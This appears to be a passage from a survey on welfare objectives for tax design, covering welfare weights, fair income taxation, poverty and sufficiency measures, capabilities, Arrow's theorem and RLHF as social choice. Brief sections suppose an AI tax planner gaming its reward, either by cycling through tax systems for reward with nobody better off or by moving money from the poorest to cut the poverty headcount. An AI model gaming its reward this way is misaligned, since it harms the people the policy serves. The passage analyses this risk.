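Poverty weights depend on spending and ignore effort. A man who takes a second job and feels no better off for it can rise above the poverty line and have his weight drop to zero. Sher's theorem requires weights that are always positive and change smoothly, so it doesn't strictly cover this sudden drop, but it does cover a version in which the weight falls gradually to a small positive number. The weights on people who would have worked without transfers have a similar flaw. Such a woman may be exactly as well off at home as in a job, yet an extra dollar for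 her gets zero weight if she stays at home.

The equality of opportunity weights are consistent. A person's weight depends on her parents' income, which she cannot change, and not on what she earns or pays in tax. Saez and Stantcheva note that their version amounts to maximizing the utility of people from disadvantaged families, which is an ordinary objective.

Some ideas of fairness can be expressed as consistent weights, but Sher doubts that all of them can. A libertarian who believes that taxation violates people's rights is not making a claim about whose dollar counts for more.

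### Whether small reforms are enough

Saez and Stantcheva consider it a disadvantage that their test cannot rank very different tax systems, though they expect only one system to pass in most applications. A finance ministry choosing between tax rates of 40 and 41 percent may not need to rank every possible tax code.

Sher answers that if a tax rate of 41 percent passes, the ministry will want to consider 42 percent. The theory is also meant to explain what a person's weight depends on, and once a designer has a rule for that, the rule applies to every tax system. Staying close to the present system does not rule out cycles either, because his proof constructs them within any range of tax systems, however narrow.

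One could also reply that real people have no consistent ranking of tax systems, so a theory of their views doesn't need one. Sher agrees that such a ranking is a lot to ask of anyone, but he thinks it is a problem if a method can represent people's views only when those views are inconsistent. Suppose a survey respondent has a consistent ranking that isn't utilitarian. If a researcher uses her answers to assign her libertarian weights, the respondent will disagree with those weights about some pair of tax systems. Sher's result applies to methods in which a government maximizes something locally. He leaves open the possibility that tax policy should follow principles without maximizing anything.

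His objection matters little for a government that makes one small reform and stops, since a single judgment cannot form a cycle, but it matters more as the chain of reforms grows longer. IDEAS, an index of economics papers, lists three later works that cite Sher, and none is a reply by Saez and Stantcheva, although such lists are often incomplete.

### What a planner would do with such weights

Neither paper discusses software, so what follows about AI tax designers is an inference. *The AI Economist* rewards its planner with the change in a score, but inconsistent weights don't produce such a score. A programmer might instead reward the planner with the weighted sum of gains and losses from each change. The total reward would then depend on the route the planner takes from one tax system to another.

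Take Sher's three regions again, and let a person's weight be 1 plus her tax divided by 50,000. The planner starts at system B and makes four moves:

| Move | Easterner's tax afterwards | Westerner's tax afterwards | Reward per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1,000 from each Easterner to a Westerner | 1,000 | 24,000 | 480 |
| Gradually swap the East's schedule with the interior's | 51,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
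| Shift 1,000 back from each Westerner to an Easterner | 50,000 | 25,000 | 520 |
| Gradually swap the schedules back | 0 | 25,000 | 0 |

The planner is back at system B with a reward of 1,000, and nobody is better off. A learning system that maximizes total reward would have an incentive to repeat the cycle.

A more cautious planner that always took the small step with the largest gain would not go in circles here. If it could make only these two kinds of move, it would stop once Easterners and Westerners paid the same tax, which would be 12,500 each if it started from B and 37,500 each if it started from A. The weights would not determine which outcome is better.

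The programmer could fix the weights at their values in the starting system, which would give the planner a score. Saez and Stantcheva use such a function in their proofs, but only to judge tax systems close to the starting one. A planner that used it to judge more distant systems would go wrong. If the weights were fixed at their values in system B, a Westerner's dollar would always count 1.5 times as much as an Easterner's, and the planner would keep taking from Easterners long after they were paying more than Westerners.

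Sher sketches a different way to represent libertarian views with a single score. The designer adds up everyone's utility and subtracts a moral penalty for the tax each person pays, choosing how much each part counts. This ranks all tax systems consistently, but it can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose the state in system A cut the tax rate in the interior from 100 to 50 percent. Each person there would earn 50,000, pay 25,000 in tax and be 12,500 better off after accounting for her effort, and nobody elsewhere would lose. A designer who counted the moral penalty for that 25,000 heavily enough would still reject the change.

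## Objectives built on responsibility, poverty, sufficiency and capabilities

Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet build fairness into the measure of how well off each person is, rather than adding a separate moral penalty to the score as Sher does. They keep an ordinary social welfare function, so their rankings of tax systems cannot contain cycles. In *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, they argue that the method can accommodate views from egalitarian to libertarian.

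### Skills people did not choose and tastes they answer for

Their fair income tax is based on the view that people should be held responsible for how much they like to work, but not for their earning power, which they do not choose. Under the compensation ideal, two people with the same tastes should be equally satisfied even if one has a higher wage. Under the laissez-faire ideal, two people with the same wage should receive the same transfer, or pay the same tax, even if one of them likes to work more.

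Suppose a cleaner earns 10 dollars an hour and an electrician earns 30, and both want to work 2,000 hours a year whatever the pay. They earn 20,000 and 60,000 dollars. Since they work the same hours, compensation requires that they have the same amount to spend, so the cleaner's net transfer must be 40,000 dollars higher than the electrician's. A second cleaner and electrician have the same wages but want to work only 1,000 hours, so they earn 10,000 and 30,000 dollars and their net transfers must differ by 20,000. But laissez-faire requires the same transfer for both cleaners and the same tax for both electricians, so the difference must be the same for both pairs, which contradicts compensation.

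A compromise leaves both pairs unequal. If each cleaner receives 15,000 and each electrician pays 15,000, the full-time electrician ends up with 10,000 more than the full-time cleaner, and the half-time electrician ends up with 10,000 less than the half-time cleaner.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's compromise uses a reference wage. The designer asks what lump sum, together with the freedom to work at the reference wage, would make a person exactly as well off as she is now. That sum is her measure of well-being, and the designer raises the lowest one as far as possible. For workers with fixed hours, it is what they have to spend minus their hours times the reference wage. If the state could see wages, it would make these payments:

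| | Earns | Transfer, reference wage 10 | Has to spend | Transfer, reference wage 30 | Has to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner, 2,000 hours | 20,000 | +15,000 | 35,000 | +25,000 | 45,000 |
| Electrician, 2,000 hours | 60,000 | −25,000 | 35,000 | −15,000 | 45,000 |
| Cleaner, 1,000 hours | 10,000 | +15,000 | 25,000 | +5,000 | 15,000 |
| Electrician, 1,000 hours | 30,000 | −5,000 | 25,000 | −15,000 | 15,000 |

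People with the same tastes always end up equally well off. Laissez-faire holds only for workers who earn the reference wage, which means the cleaners if it is 10 and the electricians if it is 30. A low reference wage is also better for people who would rather work less. Fleurbaey and Maniquet lean towards the lowest wage in the economy, partly because unskilled workers may reasonably dislike work because their jobs are bad.

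*Fair Income Tax* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006), an earlier paper, derives a similar ranking from weaker axioms. It assumes a mild version of the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement, and it rules out redistribution when everyone has the same skill. The resulting test ranks tax schedules by their highest average tax rate on low incomes, and a lower rate is better. The best schedule gives its largest subsidies to the working poor.

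### Why the lowest earnings go untaxed

In practice, states observe people's incomes but not their wages. Suppose the state pays $12,000 to a person with no earnings and gradually reduces the payment to $8,000 for a cleaner who earns $20,000 working full time at the minimum wage. If the minimum wage is the reference wage, the cleaner is the worst off, and her measure is $8,000.

If the state instead pays 8,000 dollars to everyone who earns up to 20,000, nobody's measure falls below 8,000, because anyone can still take the payment and work at the minimum wage or better. People with higher earnings have no new reason to earn less, since low earnings have become less attractive. The state saves money, and spending it on a larger payment for everyone raises the lowest measure above 8,000. The same argument applies to any schedule in which the payment varies over this range, so the best marginal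 rate is zero on earnings up to 20,000 dollars.

Above 20,000 the welfare weights are zero, so the state sets the same revenue-maximizing rates as under the ordinary maximin schedule. The two schedules differ greatly on low earnings. With an *a* of 0.3 and an elasticity of 0.25, the ordinary maximin rate was 93 percent. Both objectives depend only on the worst-off person, but they use different measures to identify her.

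This difference comes at the expense of people without earnings, who in the example lose up to 4,000 dollars before the state shares out its savings. That loss is hard to defend if they are ill rather than idle. Fleurbaey and Maniquet would then add health to the measure and ask what sum, combined with reference health, would be as good for the person as their actual situation. *Preference Responsibility versus Poverty Reduction in the Taxation of Labor Incomes* (Henry de Frahan and Maniquet, 2021) combines responsibility for tastes with an axiom of poverty reduction, and also finds zero and negative marginal rates on low incomes.

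Depending on how well-being is measured, maximin can be an argument against redistribution. If each person's reference wage is her own wage, the worst-off person is whoever bears the heaviest tax, and the best policy is to redistribute nothing. A softer libertarian version holds that everyone owes the community the earnings from a fixed share of full-time work. Fleurbaey and Maniquet applied these measures to the 2013 American tax on couples with two children. With a common reference wage of 76 percent of the minimum wage, the worst off were couples with no earnings and couples earning 25,000 dollars. With the softer libertarian version and a share of 40 percent, the worst off were the couples with the highest incomes, because their marginal tax rate was slightly above 40 percent. Priority shifted to lower incomes once the share passed 43.9 percent. If a ministry says its AI tax designer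 protects the worst off without naming the measure, the public therefore learns very little about who is protected.

Critics object that absolute priority for the worst off is extreme. Fleurbaey and Maniquet reply that even mild egalitarian axioms lead to it if the ranking must use only simple information, and that a designer who dislikes the result can weaken the axioms. A deeper objection is that people don't choose their taste for work either, since much of it comes from their families. One could judge a person's situation by the tastes she would have had without that influence, but that would override what she actually wants, which theorists of fairness have mostly refused to do.

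The objection may matter less in practice than in principle. *How much does responsibility matter in fairness measurement?* (Jacquet, Jia and Thoresen, 2026) compares two measures of welfare for Norwegian households and finds that their distributions are very similar except at the very top of the income scale.

### Comparing people at the same rank of effort

Roemer's equality of opportunity, which appeared earlier as a set of weights, separates luck from responsibility differently. It sorts people into types by circumstances they did not control, such as their parents' education, and measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Someone at the 80th percentile of income among children of uneducated parents counts as having tried as hard as someone at the 80th percentile among children of graduates, even if she earns half as much. The designer takes the outcome of the worst-off type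 at each rank and averages these outcomes over all ranks to get the score.

Suppose there are three ranks, and people from disadvantaged families always have less after tax than others at their rank. Under one tax system they have 15,000, 25,000 and 50,000 dollars, for a score of 30,000. Under another they have 20,000, 27,000 and 40,000, for a score of 29,000. Roemer's rule favours the first system, although the poorest person has 5,000 dollars less under it, because the rule treats differences between ranks as the result of effort.

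Under the laissez-faire ideal, there should be no redistribution between people with the same wage. The reference-wage compromise upholds this only for people on the reference wage, and Roemer's rule drops it. Roemer's rule gives equal weight to the income of people with the same circumstances, so if everyone had the same circumstances, the designer would maximize total income. When the outcome is income, the rule also ignores the burden of working long hours. Roemer advises against using utility instead because he wants outcomes measured in comparable units, but Fleurbaey and Maniquet see no fundamental objection to using a measure of well-being. In a model where losing money doesn't make people work more, Roemer's rule leads to the same best tax as the minimum-wage reference if the disadvantaged are the people on the minimum wage.

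In 2003, Roemer and several colleagues applied the rule to ten countries, with income as the outcome and parents' education as the only circumstance. They compared each country's average tax rate with the flat rate that would best equalize opportunity. This comparison requires a survey or register that links adults' incomes to their parents' education, and an estimate of how each type responds to taxes.

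Anything left off the list of circumstances counts as effort, even a bad school or a chronic illness. A longer list is fairer but soon becomes unusable. Ten circumstances with three levels each make 59,049 types, so in a survey of 60,000 people most types would have at most two members, and ranks within them would mean nothing.

### Poverty as a score

Many governments say they aim to reduce poverty, which suggests using the negative of a poverty measure as the objective. Who should get help depends on which of the usual measures is used. Suppose the poverty line is 100, one person has 95, another has 40, and the state has 5 to give away.

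| Measure to minimize | If the person with 95 gets the 5 | If the person with 40 gets the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poor people (headcount) | 1 | 2 |
| Total gap below the line | 60 | 60 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 3,600 | 3,050 |

A designer who minimizes the headcount helps the person with 95, who needs the money less. A designer who minimizes the total gap has no preference between the two, because a dollar counts the same for every poor person, as it does under Saez and Stantcheva's poverty weights. Minimizing the sum of squared gaps makes each person's weight proportional to their gap. With a poverty line of 100, the gaps before the transfer are 60 and 5, so a small amount given to the person with 40 counts 12 times as much as the same amount given to the person with 95.

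A planner that learns by trial and error could find a worse policy, which is to take 5 from the person with 40 and give it to the person with 95. This would need no new money and would cut the headcount from two to one, so the planner would be rewarded for it. The total gap would stay at 65, but the sum of squared gaps would rise from 3,625 to 4,225.

Poverty measures fit easily into standard optimal tax models. Zoli (2006), in *Poverty alleviation in a welfarist framework of optimal linear income taxation*, writes poverty reduction as a social welfare function in which only changes to incomes below the poverty line count. Kanbur, Keen and Tuomala (1994), in *Optimal non-linear income taxation for the alleviation of income-poverty*, look for the income tax schedule that minimizes an index of income poverty, a goal they think matches how people talk about policy.

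In the usual theory, if everyone works, the best marginal tax rate on the lowest earner is zero, for much the same reason as at the very top. Under the poverty objective, Kanbur and colleagues find that it is below zero. A worker who works one more hour is about as well off as before, because the pay just makes up for the effort. But her income is higher, and the poverty index counts only income, so the state gains by subsidizing the hour. This result applies only to the very poorest, and only if it is desirable for everybody to work. In their simulations, marginal rates on the poor were 60 to 70 percent, because the state still has to take back support as incomes rise.

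The main objection to the poverty objective is that it also ignores effort. Suppose a man earns 90 in a 30-hour week and prefers this to a 45-hour job that pays 105. If a reform pushes him into the longer job, he leaves poverty but is worse off by his own judgment. Maniquet and Neumann make this point against policies that target income alone in *Well-Being, Poverty, and Taxation*, and it is one way a poverty objective can violate the Pareto principle. A defender can answer that the taxpayers who fund support care whether a family can afford food and heating, and much less about how much free time it has.

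### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that economic equality has no moral importance in itself and that what matters is whether each person has enough, a view called sufficiency. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. Everyone would die if the units were divided equally, but eight people could survive if they each got five.

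His example uses a headcount, which is the right measure there because a person with four units dies just as a person with none does. A poverty line is rarely a line between life and death. Someone with 95 percent of a decent income has most of what it buys, so a designer who treats the line that way will neglect the poorest. Roger Crisp, who also defends a threshold, avoids this by giving people more weight the further they are below it, much as the squared gap does.

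Paula Casal raised a different objection in 2007. If nothing matters above the threshold, a sufficiency theorist has no reason to prefer a tax cut for people who barely have enough to a tax cut for billionaires. One reply is to set the threshold high. Frankfurt used "enough" to mean an amount with which a person can reasonably be content, not bare subsistence, and few countries have reached that for everyone. But a high threshold puts more people below it and makes the rule less clear about whom to help first. Liam Shields replies instead that our reasons to help people change at the threshold but do not disappear.

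A designer can include sufficiency in a score as a poverty measure, with the sufficiency threshold in place of the poverty line. It can also make sufficiency a constraint, requiring that nobody fall below the threshold while it maximizes something else. Saez's simulations for the United States show when such a floor has any effect. With an elasticity of 0.25, the utilitarian grant was 33 percent of average income and the maximin grant, which is the largest possible, was 55 percent. A floor of 30 percent would change nothing because the utilitarian grant is already larger, and no tax schedule could meet a floor of 60 percent. A floor between 33 and 55 percent would raise taxes, and the closer it was to 55, the less the other objective would matter. Under a constraint, the designer would lift the last person to the threshold however much others lost, whereas under a score it would stop when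 those losses became too large.

### What people are able to do and be

Amartya Sen objected in 1979 to judging people's lives by either their incomes or their satisfaction. Income is only a means, and people differ in what they can do with it. A woman who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need far more money than her neighbour to get to work. Satisfaction misleads because people adapt, so a person who has learned to expect little may say that she is content. Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be, such as being well fed, moving about freely or taking part in public life. A man who fasts may eat as little as a man who is starving, but he has the capability to be well fed.

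Martha Nussbaum developed the idea into a list of ten central capabilities and argued that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each. This is a sufficiency view, and a designer could write it as ten constraints. Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

The most common objection to using capabilities is that nobody knows how to weigh them against each other, for example how much mobility makes up for poor health. Sen replies that a ranking need not be complete. If one person is ahead of another in every capability, we can say who is worse off without any weights. That is enough to judge some reforms, but a planner trained on a score needs a number for every case. Defenders can add that judging people by income alone also involves weights, with all the weight on income.

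Another objection is that the capabilities approach is paternalistic. The wheelchair user might prefer cash to an accessible bus, but a state that judges her life by its own list of capabilities may give her the bus. Nussbaum replies that a capability is an option, which nobody has to use. This only partly answers the objection, because the state can't also give her the money it spent on the bus.

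One way to score capabilities is to convert them into money. Suppose the woman and her neighbour each have 25,000 dollars to spend, but she needs 9,000 for transport and care to do what he can do without that expense. Her capabilities are then equivalent to having 16,000 dollars. Under a utilitarian objective with an η of 1, an extra dollar for her should count 1.56 times as much as one for him, though an income tax treats them alike. Changing tax rates can't help her without helping everyone else at her income, so the designer needs a benefit tied to disability. Unlike a tax on height, which is based on a trait merely correlated with earning power, this benefit responds to the need itself.

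The 9,000 dollars is the cost of matching what her neighbour can do. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's measure with reference health would replace it with the amount she would pay to be free of the disability. If she has adapted and no longer minds staying at home, that amount may be small. A follower of Sen would say she is still missing something, while Fleurbaey and Maniquet would trust her own ranking of the lives open to her.

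### What the designer has to measure first

| Objective | What the designer must know besides income |
|---|---|
| Fair income tax | Wages and tastes for work |
| Equality of opportunity | Family background and other circumstances, and each person's rank among people who share them |
| Poverty or sufficiency | The threshold, and hours of work if free time counts |
| Capabilities | Health, care duties and local services, and what it costs each person to overcome a disadvantage |

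To compare the fairness of two income taxes with the minimum wage as the reference, the designer finds the smallest payment each schedule makes to people earning up to the full-time minimum wage. The better schedule is the one with the larger smallest payment. For example, a flat payment of 9,000 dollars is better than one that falls from 12,000 to 8,000 dollars over that range. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's method requires only the minimum wage and the assumption that workers at each wage level are spread over all the incomes they could earn.

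Finding the best schedule is much harder, because the designer has to predict how people with different wages and tastes will respond to each one. The search is narrower where a government can administer only a flat rate. Kanbur, Pirttilä and colleagues (2015) work out the conditions for the best flat rate in *Optimal taxation and public provision for poverty reduction*, with developing countries in mind.

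Tastes are the hardest thing to measure, because hours of work are the main evidence for them. For their calculations, Fleurbaey and Maniquet built a population of 300 household types that resembled America's, with tastes chosen so that 45 percent of households worked full time, 43 percent part time and 12 percent less than a third of full time. But a woman who wants 40 hours and can find only 20 looks the same in data on hours as a woman who wants 20. A designer who holds people responsible for their tastes will then hold the first woman responsible for a shortage of jobs. Surveys that ask people how many hours they want would help to tell these two cases apart.

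In a simulation, the programmer chooses every worker's tastes and so knows them. If all the workers have the same tastes, every reference wage gives the same ranking of workers, and the conflict between the cleaners and the electricians does not arise.

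## What the impossibility theorems rule out

The objectives described so far give priority to different people, and each has reasonable defenders. A government might try to choose among them by asking the people who will live under the tax system and combining their answers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that this can fail even with three voters.

### Three ways to split 100 dollars

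Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol have to divide 100 dollars, and each of them wants as much as possible. They are considering three splits:

| | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Y | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Z | 0 | 45 | 55 |

Ann, Ben and Carol are choosing among three ways to split a sum of money, X, Y and Z. Ann and Carol prefer Y to X, Ben and Carol prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Ben prefer X to Z. Whichever split they adopt, two of the three would vote to replace it. Adding more options doesn't solve this, because two people can always gain by taking money from the third. An AI tax designer rewarded for every change that a majority approves could therefore keep returning to policies it had already replaced, as in Sher's example with the three regions.

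If the three people vote between two of the splits and then between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. Starting with X against Y leads to Z, starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with X against Z leads to Y.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other voting rule would do better. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he set, which in plain words are:

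- The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- The result is a ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
- Nobody's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. Majority voting fails only the second, transitivity. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on each person's list, fails the fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under that rule, a voter can sometimes put her favourite on top by moving its closest rival to the bottom of her list.

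The proof is short. A group is decisive if society adopts its preference whenever all its members agree and everyone else disagrees with them. The whole population is decisive because society follows unanimous preferences.

A group that can decide how society ranks one pair of options can decide how it ranks every pair. Suppose society ranks Y above X when the group does and everyone else ranks X above Y. Let the group's members rank Y first, X second and Z third, and let everyone else rank X above both Y and Z. Society then ranks Y above X because of the group and X above Z because everyone agrees, so it ranks Y above Z. The others may rank Y and Z either way, and rankings of X must not affect how society ranks Y and Z. Society therefore ranks Y above Z whenever the group does, whatever the others think. Repeating the argument extends this to every pair.

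Suppose the smallest decisive group has at least two members, and divide it into two parts. Let one part have Ann's ranking (Y, X, Z), the other Ben's (X, Z, Y), and everyone outside the group Carol's (Z, Y, X). Both parts of the group prefer X to Z, so society ranks X above Z. If society also ranks Y above Z, the people with Ann's ranking have got their way alone, since everyone else prefers Z to Y. If it doesn't, Y must be below X, and the people with Ben's ranking have got their way alone. Either way a smaller group is decisive, which contradicts the assumption that this group was the smallest. The smallest decisive group therefore has one member, who always gets their way.

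An infinite population might have no smallest decisive group. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives a different proof of the theorem and notes that the theorem can fail with infinitely many people. This exception doesn't apply to countries, because their populations are finite.

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) restate the result as a claim that any rule meeting the other four conditions must produce a cycle for some set of rankings. They also prove that for some rankings the cycle includes every option. A ministry comparing ten tax schedules with such a rule could end up with no best schedule and no worst one.

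### Procedures and choices

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings and that have no other information about what people want. It is narrower than the political scientist William Riker's 1982 conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. A parliament that debates the matter and adopts a utilitarian objective with an inequality aversion (η) of 1 has a consistent ranking of tax schedules, and the theorem doesn't make its choice unreasonable. But the parliament can't claim that a neutral rule produced the choice from citizens' rankings alone.

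One can also relax the conditions. Arrow accepted that a rule need not handle rankings that nobody would have, such as a selfish person preferring a smaller share. Majority voting still fails, because Ann, Ben and Carol are all selfish and their votes form a cycle. Another proposal requires strict preferences to be consistent but not ties, so A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule of this kind gives each member of some group a veto. If everyone had a veto, the three splits would tie, and so would any two tax systems where switching from one to the other helped some people and hurt others.

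The fourth condition is the most disputed. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, society's new ranking need not resemble the old one. Fleurbaey proposes a weaker condition, under which the ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person finds just as good as each of the two. The fair income tax relies on this weaker condition to measure well-being with a reference wage, so it can rank tax systems without comparing how satisfied people are.

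### Comparing gains between people

Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to the limited information that Arrow allowed. When Ann, Ben and Carol move from X to Y, Ann gains 10 dollars, Carol gains 40 and Ben loses 50, but their rankings show only that two people are better off and one is worse off. A rule that treats everyone alike and uses only rankings has to treat a transfer from a surgeon to a cleaner the same as one from the cleaner to the surgeon, because in both cases one person gains and one loses.

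Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970, Sen extended Arrow's framework so that people could report utilities as numbers, and found that the impossibility remains unless those numbers are comparable between people.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that if the designer can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of well-being, conditions similar to Arrow's, together with equal treatment of persons, lead to the utilitarian sum. They also showed that if the designer can compare only levels of well-being, adding a mild concern for equality leads to a rule that puts the worst-off first and uses the next worst-off to break ties. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that if the designer can compare only levels, society must follow whoever holds some fixed position in the distribution,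 such as the worst-off or the median person.

Both kinds of rule remove the cycle from the example. The worst-off person has nothing under every split, so the worst-off rule compares the next person, who has 50 under X, 45 under Z and 40 under Y, and ranks the splits X, Z, Y. If each person's utility is the square root of their money (an η of 0.5), total utility is 14.14 for X, 14.12 for Z and 14.07 for Y, so the utilitarian ranking is the same.

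But if Carol got one percent more utility from any amount of money than Ann and Ben, Z would have the highest total. As with η, Carol's choices could not reveal this, so treating the three people as equally good at turning money into utility is a value judgment. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences about risky prospects are consistent, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then it must maximize a weighted sum of utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights either.

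### Fairness and the Pareto principle

Some people want a tax system judged partly by things other than utility, such as merit or rights. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that any method that does this will sometimes rank a situation above one that everyone prefers to it.

Suppose the state can spend 3,200 dollars on an accessible bus for the wheelchair user from the previous section, who would be just as happy with 3,000 dollars in cash. A designer scores each policy by adding up how well off people are in dollars, plus 500 points if she can get around the city. If the state instead gives her 3,000 dollars and splits the remaining 200 between her and her neighbour, both are 100 dollars better off than with the bus, but the bus still scores 300 points higher.

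The general proof works the same way. If a score depends on anything besides utility, there are two situations that score differently even though each person is equally well off in both. If everyone in the lower-scoring situation becomes slightly better off, and the improvement is small enough, its score will still be lower. Everyone then prefers the situation with the lower score.

The impossibility result applies only to methods that give every situation a number, where that number changes smoothly with the amount of some good that everyone wants. A designer can avoid the result by using fairness only to break exact ties in welfare, but then fairness will almost never matter, because two real tax systems hardly ever produce exactly the same welfare.

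In a comment, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted Kaplow and Shavell's result for a single society whose members' preferences are fixed. They objected that social choice theorists also require a welfarist to use the same rule for every set of preferences that people might have. Fairness can therefore help decide how to measure well-being, even if the objective then depends on nothing else. For example, the fair income tax never ranks a tax system above one that everyone prefers, and fairness enters it through the reference wage. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but replied that the point was irrelevant to their target, which was principles such as making the punishment fit the crime. Those principles use information other than utility within one society.

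The result leaves three ways to bring fairness into tax design. The designer can build fairness into the measure of well-being, accept an objective that sometimes goes against everyone's wishes, or do without an overall objective, as Saez and Stantcheva do. Sher argues that their approach avoids the conflict between fairness and the Pareto principle only because it has no overall objective, and he would rather reconsider the principle.

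Sen's liberal paradox (1970) is an earlier conflict of this kind. It arises when society gives each person the final say over some private matter but also follows unanimous preferences. In Sen's example, a prude and a man with racier tastes have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man most wants the prude to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants nobody to read it. The prude has the final say on whether he reads it or nobody does, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The other man has the same say over his own reading, so his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it, so the ranking is a cycle. An objective that gives people rights over their earnings can create the same conflict.

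### Asking citizens for a number

Instead of collecting rankings, a government could ask each citizen which η the tax designer should use. A number carries more information than a ranking, provided people mean the same thing by it. Carol may answer 3 without realising that a dollar given to one person would then count for only an eighth as much as a dollar given to someone with half as much to spend.

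Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol choose 0.5, 1 and 3 for η. The mean is 1.5 and the median is 1. If Carol chooses 6 instead, the mean rises to 2.5 and the median stays at 1. If the system uses the mean, her change hardly affects the best top tax rate, which barely depends on η above 1. But the weight of someone with twice as much to spend as a person whose weight is 1 falls from 0.35 to 0.18, which matters for the rates on middle incomes.

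If the government uses the mean, Ann and Ben have a reason to exaggerate too. On a form that accepts numbers from 0 to 10, they would both end up answering 0, Carol would answer 9, and the mean would be 3. Carol gets exactly what she wants because the scale has more room above her view than below theirs.

The median prevents this if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it on either side. Carol can't raise the median by answering more than 3, and answering less than 1 would lower it, taking it further from what she wants. Ann could likewise only move it away from her favourite, and Ben already has his. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median favourite also wins a majority vote against every alternative.

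The splits of 100 dollars don't have this structure. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's cycle isn't single-peaked in any ordering of the options. This is because each option is somebody's last choice, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last.

The median rule still leaves the government a choice. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that one can add "phantom" voters with fixed answers without giving anyone a reason to lie. With two phantoms at 0, the median of the five answers is Ann's 0.5. With both at 10 it is Carol's 3, and with one at each end it is Ben's 1. So even if every citizen answers honestly, whoever places the phantoms largely decides whose view prevails.

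### When the weights have several dimensions

An objective usually needs more than one number. Suppose the government also asks how many times as much a dollar should count if it goes to a disabled person, and takes the median answer to each question separately. Ann wants an η of 0.5 and double weight, Ben wants 1 and triple, and Carol wants 3 and no extra weight. Carol thinks an η of 3 already protects disabled people, most of whom have low incomes. If η were 1, she too would want triple weight.

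If everyone is honest, η is 1 and disabled people get double weight. If Carol instead asks for triple weight, disabled people get triple weight, which she prefers when η is 1. Taking the median no longer stops people from gaining by answering falsely, because what Carol wants on one question depends on how the other is settled. It would still do so if each person's view on one question were independent of the other.

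Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a rule can produce three or more outcomes, people may rank them in any way, and nobody ever gains from a false report, the rule is a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. If the government drew one of the three citizens at random and used her numbers, nobody would have a reason to lie, because each citizen's numbers would matter only if she were drawn. But the whole country would have a one in three chance of living under Carol's weights.

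### What research on AI alignment adds

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine conflicting views. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind they tend to pick. Since 2023, a growing number of papers have treated this as a social choice problem. Researchers have found that pooling everyone's comparisons can give minorities too little weight, and they have proposed alternatives, including a maximin version and training rules that are harder to manipulate.

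*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the model's answers, so each person's welfare is a linear function of the model's average behaviour. Under this assumption, nobody has a reason to lie if each question is settled by a separate vote, or if one person is drawn at random to decide. A single trained model can reproduce that lottery through the randomness of its answers. These results don't contradict the older theorems, which allow a wider range of preferences.

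They also find that ordinary training on pooled comparisons has, on average, the same effect as having each question answered by a random member of the group that made the comparisons. The company therefore sets the weights when it decides whom to hire to make them, even if nobody writes a weight down.

If a designer of taxes and transfers maximizes total welfare but requires that nobody fall below some floor, the result is the same as maximizing a weighted sum of welfare with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below it. Choosing a floor therefore implicitly sets welfare weights.

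These methods were tested on four sets of human choices, including 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot answers. On the chatbot data, the utilitarian objective, pooled training and the random draw all left some people worse off than if the model had answered at random. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mostly because of a few people with unusual preferences. In theory, the random draw can lose almost all of the possible welfare when a small group cares strongly about something and a large majority cares weakly about the opposite, though the loss was limited in these data. The welfare totals depend on the kind of comparison between people that Sen described. The model infers how strongly people care from how consistently they choose, so a person who answers erratically counts as caring less.

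Voting question by question is harder to apply to taxes because a budget has to add up. Suppose Ann wants no changes, Ben wants a larger grant paid for by higher taxes, and Carol wants a larger grant paid for by spending less on roads. A majority supports the larger grant, but a different majority rejects each way of paying for it. An AI tax designer would need a rule for choosing among complete budgets, and majority voting over complete budgets can produce Condorcet's cycle.

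## What AI tax planners in simulated economies were told to maximise

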